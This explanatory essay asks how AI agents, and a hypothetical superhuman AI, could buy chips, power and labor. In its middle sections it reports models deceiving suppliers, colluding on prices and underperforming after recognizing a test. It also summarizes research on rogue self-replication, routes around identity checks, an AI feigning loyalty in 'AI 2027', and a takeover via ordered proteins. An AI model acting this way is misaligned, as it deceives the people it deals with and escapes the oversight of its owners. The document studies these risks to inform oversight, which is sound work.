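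Pay has risen fastest where companies are building data centers. The table's first two rows come from an analysis by the accounting firm KPMG, which Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*. The third comes from payroll records in Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America’s AI Data Center Hotspots*.

| Measure | Closer to data centers | Comparison |
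|---|---|---|
| Pay growth at electrical contractors, year to early 2026 | 6.7%, non-residential | 2.6%, residential |
| Yearly pay growth in key trades, 2024–2026 | nearly 7%, the 12 states building most | about 4%, all US industries |
| Median monthly pay in seven trades | $5,634, hotspot counties | $5,262, other counties |

Workers who change jobs can gain far more than the average wage increase. Oxford Economics cites reports of specialists doubling their wages by moving to data centers. In Abilene, Texas, electricians have left local employers for sites paying at least triple, according to a CNBC report summarized in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). Average wages rise more slowly because they include workers who stayed in their jobs.

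Developers can easily afford these raises. Suppose a 100-megawatt site pays 1,000 electricians an extra $100,000 each for a year's work. That adds up to $100 million, or about 21 days of rent at the $1.75 billion a year used earlier, so the raises pay for themselves if the site opens three weeks sooner because of them. Developers also pay for overtime, travel, meals and housing.

Many construction firms still can't find enough workers. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 87% of construction firms had openings for manual workers. Among firms looking for electricians, 81% had trouble finding them. Half of all firms said candidates lacked the necessary skills or licenses, and 42% had new hires who never showed up or soon quit. Labor shortages had delayed projects at 42% of firms, while shortages of electrical equipment had delayed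 projects at 29%.

The association lobbies for training money and for easier hiring of foreign workers, so it benefits from evidence of a shortage. But its survey also found that 37% of firms had cut their staff by at least 5% in the past year, slightly more than the share that had grown by that much. Construction workers were therefore not scarce everywhere, and the shortage was worst in particular trades and places.

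Some of the extra workers may have come from housebuilding. In the year to November, contractors who work on houses lost 27,800 jobs, while those who work on data centers, factories and offices gained 80,600. Even if 27,800 workers moved from housing to non-residential work, they would account for only about a third of the gain. The association's chief economist, Ken Simonson, blames the housing slump mainly on high mortgage rates and house prices.

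Filling a vacancy in the skilled trades takes an average of 56 days, only two days longer than for desk jobs, according to figures from the recruitment company Randstad reported by ConstructConnect. But training someone new takes years. An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, with about 8,000 hours of paid work plus classes, so a person who starts this month will qualify around 2031. Apprentices do useful work long before then, but qualified electricians have to supervise them, which limits how many a site can take.

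*Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* (Smith) estimates that the country will need 140,000 electricians, welders and other trades workers for AI data centers by 2030. Apprenticeships would have to grow by 50%, with more instructors to match. Immigration could bring in trained people sooner, but Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration's crackdown has largely cut off that supply.

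Builders can also reduce the skill each job needs, as wartime factories did. Some now assemble whole electrical rooms in factories, where less experienced workers repeat the same steps, and truck the finished rooms to the site. An AI system that guided a novice through a repair by phone might also reduce the skill needed. Licensed electricians would still have to make or approve the final connections on site.

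### What robots can take over

Most construction robots do one repetitive job. Machines already on sale can drill holes in ceilings, print a building's layout on the floor or tie steel reinforcing bars. An electrician's work is much more varied, and includes pulling cable through crowded ceilings and tracing faults in equipment that is installed slightly differently at each site.

Contractors in the association's survey expect AI to change their firms' office work most. Two-thirds named estimating and bidding, and nearly as many named contract review and scheduling. Better schedules could save some labor on site by reducing the time crews spend waiting for each other.

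Robots that could do most of an electrician's work would ease the shortage only as fast as factories could build them. If factories made 1,000 robots a month and each robot did the work of two people, it would take almost six years to match the 140,000 workers in Smith's estimate.

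## What can an AI agent with money buy today?

The money AI agents spend in late 2026 is almost always their owners'. Nearly every way an agent can pay for a server or an electrician depends on a person or company that a bank has already checked.

### Accounts, mandates and wallets

The simplest way for an agent to spend money is through its owner's account. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses. It gave the agent running its shop a budget and a corporate card, according to Trend Hunter's *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market* (2026). Andon Labs is the bank's customer, and a supplier may never learn that software placed the order.

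Payment companies have also built systems that let a seller check an agent's authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed digital records called mandates. A user might sign a mandate for one pair of running shoes costing up to $150, and the seller can confirm that the agent's order fits it. Visa and Mastercard announced schemes in April 2025 that give an agent a substitute card number with limits set by the cardholder. All of these systems work only for agents whose owners already have a card or an account.

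Cryptocurrency doesn't require an account. A wallet is essentially a secret key, and any software that has the key can send the money. In 2025, the exchange company Coinbase launched a system that lets an agent pay a website a few cents without registering first. The payments are in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay worth one dollar. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents move assets or trade, as well as read data.

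Few landlords, utilities or large clouds accept cryptocurrency directly, and the exchanges that convert it into dollars ask customers to identify themselves. The companies behind the largest stablecoins can also freeze tokens. Truth Terminal, the best-known wealthy chatbot, promoted a joke cryptocurrency in 2024 and had a wallet worth more than a million dollars, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the wallet.

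### Who is bound when an agent signs

An AI agent is not a legal person, so its contracts bind whoever it acts for. American law has allowed such contracts for about 25 years. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two computer programs can form a contract even if no human reviews the terms. A federal law from 2000 requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds.

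Owners can rarely avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In Singapore, a fault at an exchange led a trading program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had no right to. The law is less settled when an agent exceeds its instructions. A seller may be able to hold the owner to the deal if the owner made it appear that the agent had authority, but few courts have applied that rule to AI.

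Forming a company around an agent would solve some of these problems. The company could own chips, hold a bank account and sign a lease, and its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Since 2021, Wyoming has let software manage certain limited liability companies. But somebody has to form the company, and banks ask which people own and control it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, a corporation's directors must be human. Law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some state laws would allow a company with no human members, run entirely by software. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period. A new company would also have no credit history, which rules out most large orders.

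Andon Labs carries the obligations for the shop its AI agent, Luna, manages. According to the podcast episode *World's first AI store manager*, Luna signed the lease out of its $100,000 budget, but blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed it, for three years, and then handed the space over to Luna. If the shop closes early, Andon Labs will owe the rent. Luna interviewed and chose two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them, as Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) notes.

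### Running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the longest-running experiment of this kind, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in a San Francisco office lunchroom. A version of Anthropic's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The first version of Claudius lost money in early 2025. It sold tungsten cubes below cost, and The Decoder reports that it turned down $100 for a product worth $15.

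For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what each item had cost, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting. Most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. The business was still tiny, with sales of $2,649 toward a quarterly target of $15,000, according to one internal message. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to enforce discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

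Claudius had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase, which was probably wise given Claudius's mistakes. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to lock in a January price for 400 pounds of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing the system in their newsroom talked it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

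Andon Labs' café in Stockholm is a better test of buying things in the physical world. Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, had a budget of about $21,000. Within days of getting the lease, it had listed the registrations and approvals the café needed, noted the deadline for a $13,000 deposit and advertised for baristas. It hired two (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*). It also arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

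Mona bought things easily, but its choices were often poor. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, probably because it had lost track of earlier orders. About a month after opening, the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, though one-time setup costs explain much of the spending (Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*). By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the AI model cost as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a reporter's account that the San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

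A small business with a sponsor was able to turn money into premises, power and staff within weeks and with few difficulties. Turning those back into money was much harder, and an agent that can't do it can't replenish the budget it spends.

### The newest models as shopkeepers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests the same skills in a simulation, which makes it possible to compare models. Each model gets $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model finds suppliers online and orders by email. Some suppliers overcharge or substitute worse goods, and even reliable ones can go out of business.

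OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark's designers calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's balance.

A more capable model does not always do better. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came twelfth in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognized the test, suspected that its trading partners were fake, and ordered in such small lots that it missed wholesale prices. The partners were in fact simulated, so the result may be weak evidence of how it would trade with real suppliers.

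Some of the profits came from conduct that could get a real owner sued. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a policy to hide duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that competing models in an earlier contest coordinated their prices, and that the model that had proposed a minimum price soon undercut it. A real supplier could stop dealing with such a customer and would remember the company behind it.

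### Agents that have escaped their owners

An agent outside its owner's control would have no company card and nobody to sign contracts for it. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of the research nonprofit METR asked whether future AI systems in this position could earn money and buy computing power. They found no decisive barrier. They estimated that a 5% share of one common type of online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they did not expect basic customer checks to stop such systems from getting chips.

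At the October price of $2.74 an hour, $200 million would rent about 8,300 H100s for a year. But METR published its analysis when rental prices were falling and providers had spare chips. In March 2026 the market was sold out, so providers could choose among customers with long payment records. The November export rule also gives American sellers more reason to refuse a large customer they can't identify.

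*RepliBench*, from the UK's AISI, directly tests some of the necessary skills. It divides self-replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other computers, into 20 groups of tasks, using simulated services where possible. In April 2025, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but all of them failed the identity check. AISI concluded that they would have serious trouble using ordinary finance without human help, though it expected later models to do better on the identity check.

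Scores rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI warns that its tasks are simpler than real-world ones, and it considered those models unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 models' failures are weak evidence about what today's models can do.

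### Three budgets and four deadlines

The table estimates what an agent could have working by each deadline if it acts openly for a well-known American company that handles the signatures and checks. It uses these round prices:

- $3.53 per hour for an H100 on demand, and $2.74 on a one-year contract
- $5 per hour for an H200 in a very large block
- $32,000 per H100-equivalent to own, including servers and building
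- $40 million per megawatt for a complete site

| Budget | A day | A month | A year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8 H100s, paid for two weeks; a free server | the same, or dozens of errands; the budget | one H100 for about four months; the budget | nothing more; the budget |
| $10 million | perhaps 64 H100s; free servers and account quotas | about 400 connected H100s for a year; blocks of that size | about 300 H100-equivalents of its own; chip deliveries | a site of a quarter of a megawatt; the budget |
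| $10 billion | perhaps 500 H100s from several clouds; contract talks | the first chips of a very large lease; owners with spare capacity | 50,000 H200s, more if other blocks come free; few sellers | a 250-megawatt site with about 310,000 H100-equivalents; power, then local approval |

Each cell gives what the agent could get, then the first difficulty it would meet. The chip counts for the first day are guesses, and the agent would get far fewer chips in a month like March 2026.

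Small sums convert into compute faster than large ones. An agent with $10,000 can commit all of it on the first day. Renting 64 chips for a month uses about $165,000, which is less than 2% of a $10 million budget, and renting 500 chips for a month uses about 0.01% of a $10 billion budget. The small buyer pays more for each chip-hour, though.

Extra time helps the largest buyer most. Waiting three years does almost nothing for the $10,000 agent, which lacked only money. The $10 billion agent needs the time to find sellers, get chips delivered and connect power. Its main obstacle changes from paperwork to physical supply and then to other people's consent. A very large tenant can sometimes go faster, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus 1, but only if an owner has an entire data center to rent.

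Splitting a large budget into small orders helps only up to a point. A thousand agents with $10,000 each would together try to rent 8,000 H100s for the same two weeks, and would soon compete for the same available servers. The chips they got would also be too scattered for most large training runs.

### The same budgets without a sponsor

An agent with no company behind it could probably spend $10,000 on small rentals and errands, where sellers do little to check their buyers. But it could not sue a seller who kept the money without delivering, and it could lose its account at any time.

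With $10 million, identity becomes the first obstacle. A provider renting out several hundred connected chips wants to know who owns the customer, and banks ask where the money came from. The agent might get part of the way with many small purchases, but it would have to keep all of those accounts open. If each had a 5% chance of closure every month, an invented figure, only 54% would survive a year:

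0.95^12 ≈ 0.54

Even three years would not help an agent with $10 billion much, because a 250-megawatt site needs a named owner for its permits, a customer the utility will accept and, often, someone to appear at a public hearing. The agent would need a person or company to act for it, and that person or company would legally own the chips and have the right to switch them off.

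## Would these limits stop a superhuman AI or only delay it?

AI agents in late 2026 can barely run a café, so their difficulties are a poor guide to what would hold back a superhuman AI, meaning one that does nearly all intellectual work better than the best people. Such a system could presumably earn more money and plan better, but at first it would still face waiting lists for turbines, zoning boards and export licences. How much each would matter depends on what kind of limit it is.

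### Delay, rate and ceiling

Suppose an AI's physical resources, such as its chips and power plants, double every year. Friction can change that growth in three ways. It can delay the start, it can make every doubling take longer, or it can set a ceiling that the AI never passes. Without a ceiling, the time to reach a given size is:

time = initial delay + (doubling time × number of doublings)

Growing 1,000-fold takes about ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024.

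| Friction | Time to grow 10-fold | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None, with a doubling every year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Three-year delay at the start | 6.3 years | 13 years |
| Each doubling takes two years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| Ceiling at 20 times the starting size | 3.3 years | never |

At tenfold growth, the three-year delay and the slower rate have almost the same effect, and the ceiling has none yet. An observer who saw an AI fall three years behind this early could not tell which kind of limit had caused it.

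A delay that recurs in every round of building becomes a slower rate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, works out the effect in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026). Suppose machines make only more machines, and each new one sits idle for a fixed lag before it starts work. Then:

growth rate = machines built per working machine per year × e^(−growth rate × lag)

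Machines that would double in number every year without a lag would double only about every 2.7 years with a four-year lag, so growing 1,000-fold would take 27 years instead of 10. If the machines were twice as productive, they would still take 2 years to double. A four-year wait for grid power would therefore delay an AI's 1,000-fold growth by four years if it happened once, but by 17 years if everything the AI built had to go through it.

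### Which waits intelligence could shorten

The obstacles to buying compute, power and labor come down to physical time, other people's consent and price, and many combine two of these.

| Obstacle | Main cause | What a superhuman AI could try | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 months to process a wafer | physical time | get more work out of each chip | most of the processing time |
| 128 weeks for a large transformer | price, through a queue | outbid others, simplify designs, plan new factories | about 3 months of manufacturing |
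| Up to 2 years for a grid study | consent | do the calculations in hours | the operator's approval, then construction |
| Rezoning or an export licence | consent | offer better terms, find a willing town | a decision that belongs to someone else |
| High chip rents | price | earn more, or need fewer chips | competing bids for a limited stock |
| 4–5 years to train an electrician | physical time and consent | guide novices step by step | licensing rules |

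Most of the wait for a transformer is time spent in a queue. Binder leaves queues out of his long-run growth rates because an economy that kept building transformer factories would not have long queues. That is reasonable for the tenth doubling but misleading for the first, because there is already a queue today and the factories that would shorten it still have to be built.

Other delays have a physical minimum. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and engineers have to raise the yield of a new chip process gradually. Binder assumes that AI could start up new plants and run most production about three times as fast as now, but could shorten farming cycles by only a fifth. He also assumes there are no regulatory delays, which is a large assumption about what other people will agree to.

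A superhuman negotiator might offer a town better terms than today's developers do, or find the one county that wants the project. But November's local ballots went heavily against data centers, although the industry had plenty of money to make its case. Even a very persuasive AI would also have to wait for the council to meet before it could get approval.

An AI can avoid some purchases by using the same chips better. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander attributes about half of AI's growth since 2020 to better algorithms. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that algorithmic efficiency doubles at least once a year. At that pace, a fixed set of chips would do at least eight times as much work after three years, and the AI would need no new seller or permit.

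Automated AI researchers could speed this up, though probably not in proportion to their numbers, because they need chips for experiments. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year.

### The case for mere delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute on the dangers of superintelligence, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI. According to their companion page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, one of that chapter's topics is whether the AI would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead.

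Yudkowsky described a possible shortcut in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. An AI could email DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuade or pay someone to mix the proteins. The mixture would assemble into tiny machines that could build better ones. This plan needs a few small orders and no new data center or turbine, so queues for large equipment would hardly affect it. Living cells show that microscopic self-copying machines are possible. Nobody knows whether an AI could design useful ones without years of experiments, and we can't find out from today's prices and lead times.

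*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that relies on more ordinary industry. In one of its two endings, an AI persuades the American government in 2028 that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same case about America in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where officials waive red tape and AI plans production. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs build factories under the AI's instructions. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month and their economy takes a year or less to double.

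Consent is easy to obtain in this scenario because two rival governments each fear losing. According to the scenario, the plot would work even if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible in a national emergency, but harder to reconcile with the past two years, in which ordinary lobbyists have lost many votes over single data centers.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, give growth figures for three stages:

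- AI directs human workers, which raises physical output about tenfold. They get this from better workers (2 times), better-run firms (3 times) and people moving from office work to manual work (2 times).
- Robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling in number about once a year at first.
- Microscopic machines take over, and doubling times fall to weeks or days.

The one-year figure comes from two calculations. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so factories that made only more factories could copy themselves in about two years. Better management by AI might halve that. The second calculation assumes a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly raises the estimate to about a year.

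Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the rate doubles after every three, the first ten population doublings take about 5.4 years, instead of 10 years at a constant rate of one doubling a year. They call their work a rough research note, and they give the initial doubling time as about a year in one place and a few years in another. They also assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their own bodies, and that raw materials will not limit production.

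In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another to estimate how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers replaced every worker. He reaches a similar pace. His estimate far exceeds present growth mainly because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce rather than investing it. Today, more factories would be useless without workers to staff them, but an automated economy could also build the robots and computers to run them.

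| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time | Important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, early | robots | about 1 year, perhaps a few | AI controls robots as well as people control their bodies |
| Davidson and Hadshar, late | robots | days or weeks | costs keep falling with experience |
| *AI 2027* | economy of the special zones | 1 year or less | governments waive the rules |
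| Binder, main estimate | a fully automated economy | about 1 year | nearly all output goes into growth |
| Binder, half reinvested | the same | 20 months | people consume the other half |
| Binder, new production methods | the same | 4–8 months | no regulatory delay |

Those doubling times apply to an economy that has already changed. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in the next two. American power plants have a capacity of roughly 1,300 gigawatts, so doubling that in four years would mean adding an average of 325 gigawatts a year. Developers planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026, which would be a record. Industry has expanded faster than this in wartime, but in PJM's auctions even very high prices brought little new supply within 18 months. Binder's model therefore includes a slow start of several years, during which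 most of the frictions of 2026 would still matter.

### The case for lasting limits

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. As a review on the legal site Jotwell explains, the essay separates three steps: inventing a technology, turning it into useful products, and spreading it through society. A better model mainly speeds up the first step. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and their work to suit the motors.

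In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend this to AI that improves itself. They write that many limits on a system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, and that people can act on those limits when they deploy it. The phrase "and should be" makes the claim partly a recommendation. A licence or a required human signature limits an AI only as long as people insist on it.

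The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* has less force against the kind of AI considered here. According to a critic's reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the original paper calls superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, and its account of how people and AI will divide up work does not cover superintelligence.

Economists have a more formal reason to expect a ceiling. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model an economy in which tasks cannot easily stand in for one another, so the ones that are hardest to improve hold back the rest. For example, let machines do 95% of the work and people 5%, with each input starting at 1:

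output = 1 ÷ (0.95 ÷ machine input + 0.05 ÷ human input)

Raising machine input 100-fold raises output about 17-fold, and raising it 1,000-fold raises output 19.6-fold. Output can never reach 20 times its starting level while human input stays the same. But if machines learn to do the last 5% too, that limit disappears. The economists' paper also describes cases of explosive growth.

Binder accepts similar arithmetic but draws the opposite conclusion. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone could move to that task. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. He may be right about tasks like packing boxes, but better machines alone won't remove the need for a person where the law requires one, such as to approve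 a permit.

Economists also predict that people will spend more of their income on things made by humans as machine-made goods get cheaper. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally Bananas*, points out that the output of everything else can still double every year while this happens. Even if human services such as haircuts came to make up most of GDP, that would do little to hinder an AI trying to get chips and electricity.

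Raw materials and energy set a high ceiling on growth. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* warns that at 10% annual growth the large economies would soon run out of land, water and energy. Binder finds that only oil would run short early, and that replacing fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth is about 500 times the energy people use now, which leaves room for nine doublings. The Persuasion essay's better argument is that designers of physical products have to build, fail and change the design, and that no simulation fully replaces this process. That need for physical testing would slow growth at many steps without stopping it.

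Intelligence may have diminishing returns. Noahpinion, an economics blog, quotes a series of posts that compares becoming smarter to making a ball rounder, where further improvement eventually becomes hard to notice. According to the same posts, machines would still have other advantages, such as speed and memory. Even if there is a limit to how good a plan can be, an AI might be able to carry out many plans at once.

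Chip production is the limit most likely to hold for some years. A reader of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) argued that doubling the output of the most advanced chips every year would be hard with current technology. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but that he had not studied the sector in detail. An input can be a small share of the cost and still be hard to expand, as with electrical transformers, and every maker of the most advanced chips depends on ASML's machines.

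This concentration also affects whether regulation can last. Binder expects rules to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because any place that banned the robots would lose the profits to a neighbor. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in such a race. Data centers refused in one place have moved to other counties within months. But the export controls of 2026, which work through a few suppliers, seemed to cap what Chinese buyers could get. A ban on robots made from common parts would be harder to enforce than a limit on advanced chips.

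Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his estimates. Someone who shared the episode on a forum commented that the analysis shows an explosion is possible but reveals little about how likely it is. The same is true of all the growth figures above, which measure how fast machines could multiply if people let them.

### What intelligence cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei takes a position between the view that superhuman AI would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little. He borrows a question from economics and asks how much one more unit of intelligence helps when other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots.

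He lists five things that intelligence needs or cannot overcome:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- data that nobody has collected yet
- complexity that makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, including laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei expects these limits to slow AI greatly at first and less over time as it finds ways around them. He predicts that few will be permanent, though AI cannot get around the laws of physics. He also imagines new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy for medical trials, which would serve the same purpose as the special zones in *AI 2027*.

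In discussing human constraints, he assumes a well-behaved AI that would accept a slower path rather than break laws or harm people. He sets aside an AI that does not share these aims as a separate problem. For that AI, a permit requirement matters only if somebody can enforce it. Breaking the law doesn't remove every constraint, since someone still has to install a stolen electrical transformer.

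A commenter in the discussion thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be bypassed. That is a good objection to claims that the limits are permanent, but a much weaker one to claims that they would cause a delay, because a workaround takes time to find and then to build.

### An AI that already has the chips

The company that trains an AI already has a very large number of chips, so the AI would not have to start by buying its own. Amodei expects the computers used to train a powerful model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

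A rough calculation supports that scale. Binder uses an estimate that a server with eight recent chips does 30 times as many operations a second as it takes to match a human brain. The roughly 325,000 chips that Anthropic first rented from SpaceX would then match about 1.2 million people thinking without a break. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, but even the low end is about 12,000 people.

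In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a model run at about 50 times human speed inside their developer's data center. The model has goals its developer did not intend, but it does not try to escape, because it can expect more computing power and responsibility if it keeps appearing loyal. The American government draws up plans to seize other companies' data centers and give them to this developer, which would raise the developer's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The AI would gain the extra chips without paying for them or passing an identity check.

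High rents and suspicious sellers are weak protection against a superhuman AI. The chip owner's ability to see what the AI's copies are doing and switch them off matters more. The AI would depend on that owner for control of its chips, much as an agent today depends on the company that signs contracts for it.

A superhuman AI would also depend on people for electricity and spare parts. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could keep itself running and growing if everyone died, which would require robots to operate the mines, chip plants and power stations. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

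Cotra and Lee differ mainly over robots and practical know-how. Cotra thinks today's robots are limited more by their software than their hardware, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee points to robot hands that cannot feel properly and motors that wear out in a week. He also suspects that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants from textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could relearn the rest by trial and error.

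Both think an AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces well before robots replaced them. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of people, spread across every mine and cable route, and he hopes they would refuse. Until robots can do that work, an AI that harmed people on a large scale would damage its own supply of power and parts.

### What a delay is worth

A delay helps people only if they notice something wrong and act on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have a 4% chance each month of discovering that an AI is working against them, and a one-in-four chance of responding effectively once they do. A one-year delay then gives them about a 10% chance of stopping it:

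(1 − 0.96^12) × 0.25 ≈ 0.10

A three-year delay raises this to 19%. Keeping the delay at one year but raising the chance of an effective response to three in four gives 29%, so on these figures being ready to act helps more than two extra years of delay.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which noticing a problem isn't enough to stop the AI. Researchers find signs that the AI is deceiving them, a whistleblower tells the press, and Congress issues subpoenas. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the scenario's other ending, which starts from the same vote, people choose to slow down and they keep control.

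Time can also help the AI. At 50 times human speed, a three-year wait for a grid connection gives each copy the equivalent of 150 years to think, though thinking doesn't speed up the construction itself. Near the end of the scenario, the AI waits unusually long before it acts, and people trust it more with each week that passes without incident. If trust grows this way, the 4% in the example would fall over time, and later years of delay would add much less than earlier ones.

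People also disagree about how to use a delay. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for preparing in advance, because events could move too fast for institutions that learn by slow trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), prefer to make society more resilient to many kinds of shocks. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

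Some of these limits slow an AI's plans and also make them easier to notice. A new power plant or data center is visible from the air, and its owner usually has to apply for permits and often has to face a public hearing. Making software more efficient or placing a small order for proteins leaves no such trace. A government that waives permit rules to build faster would also lose some of this warning.
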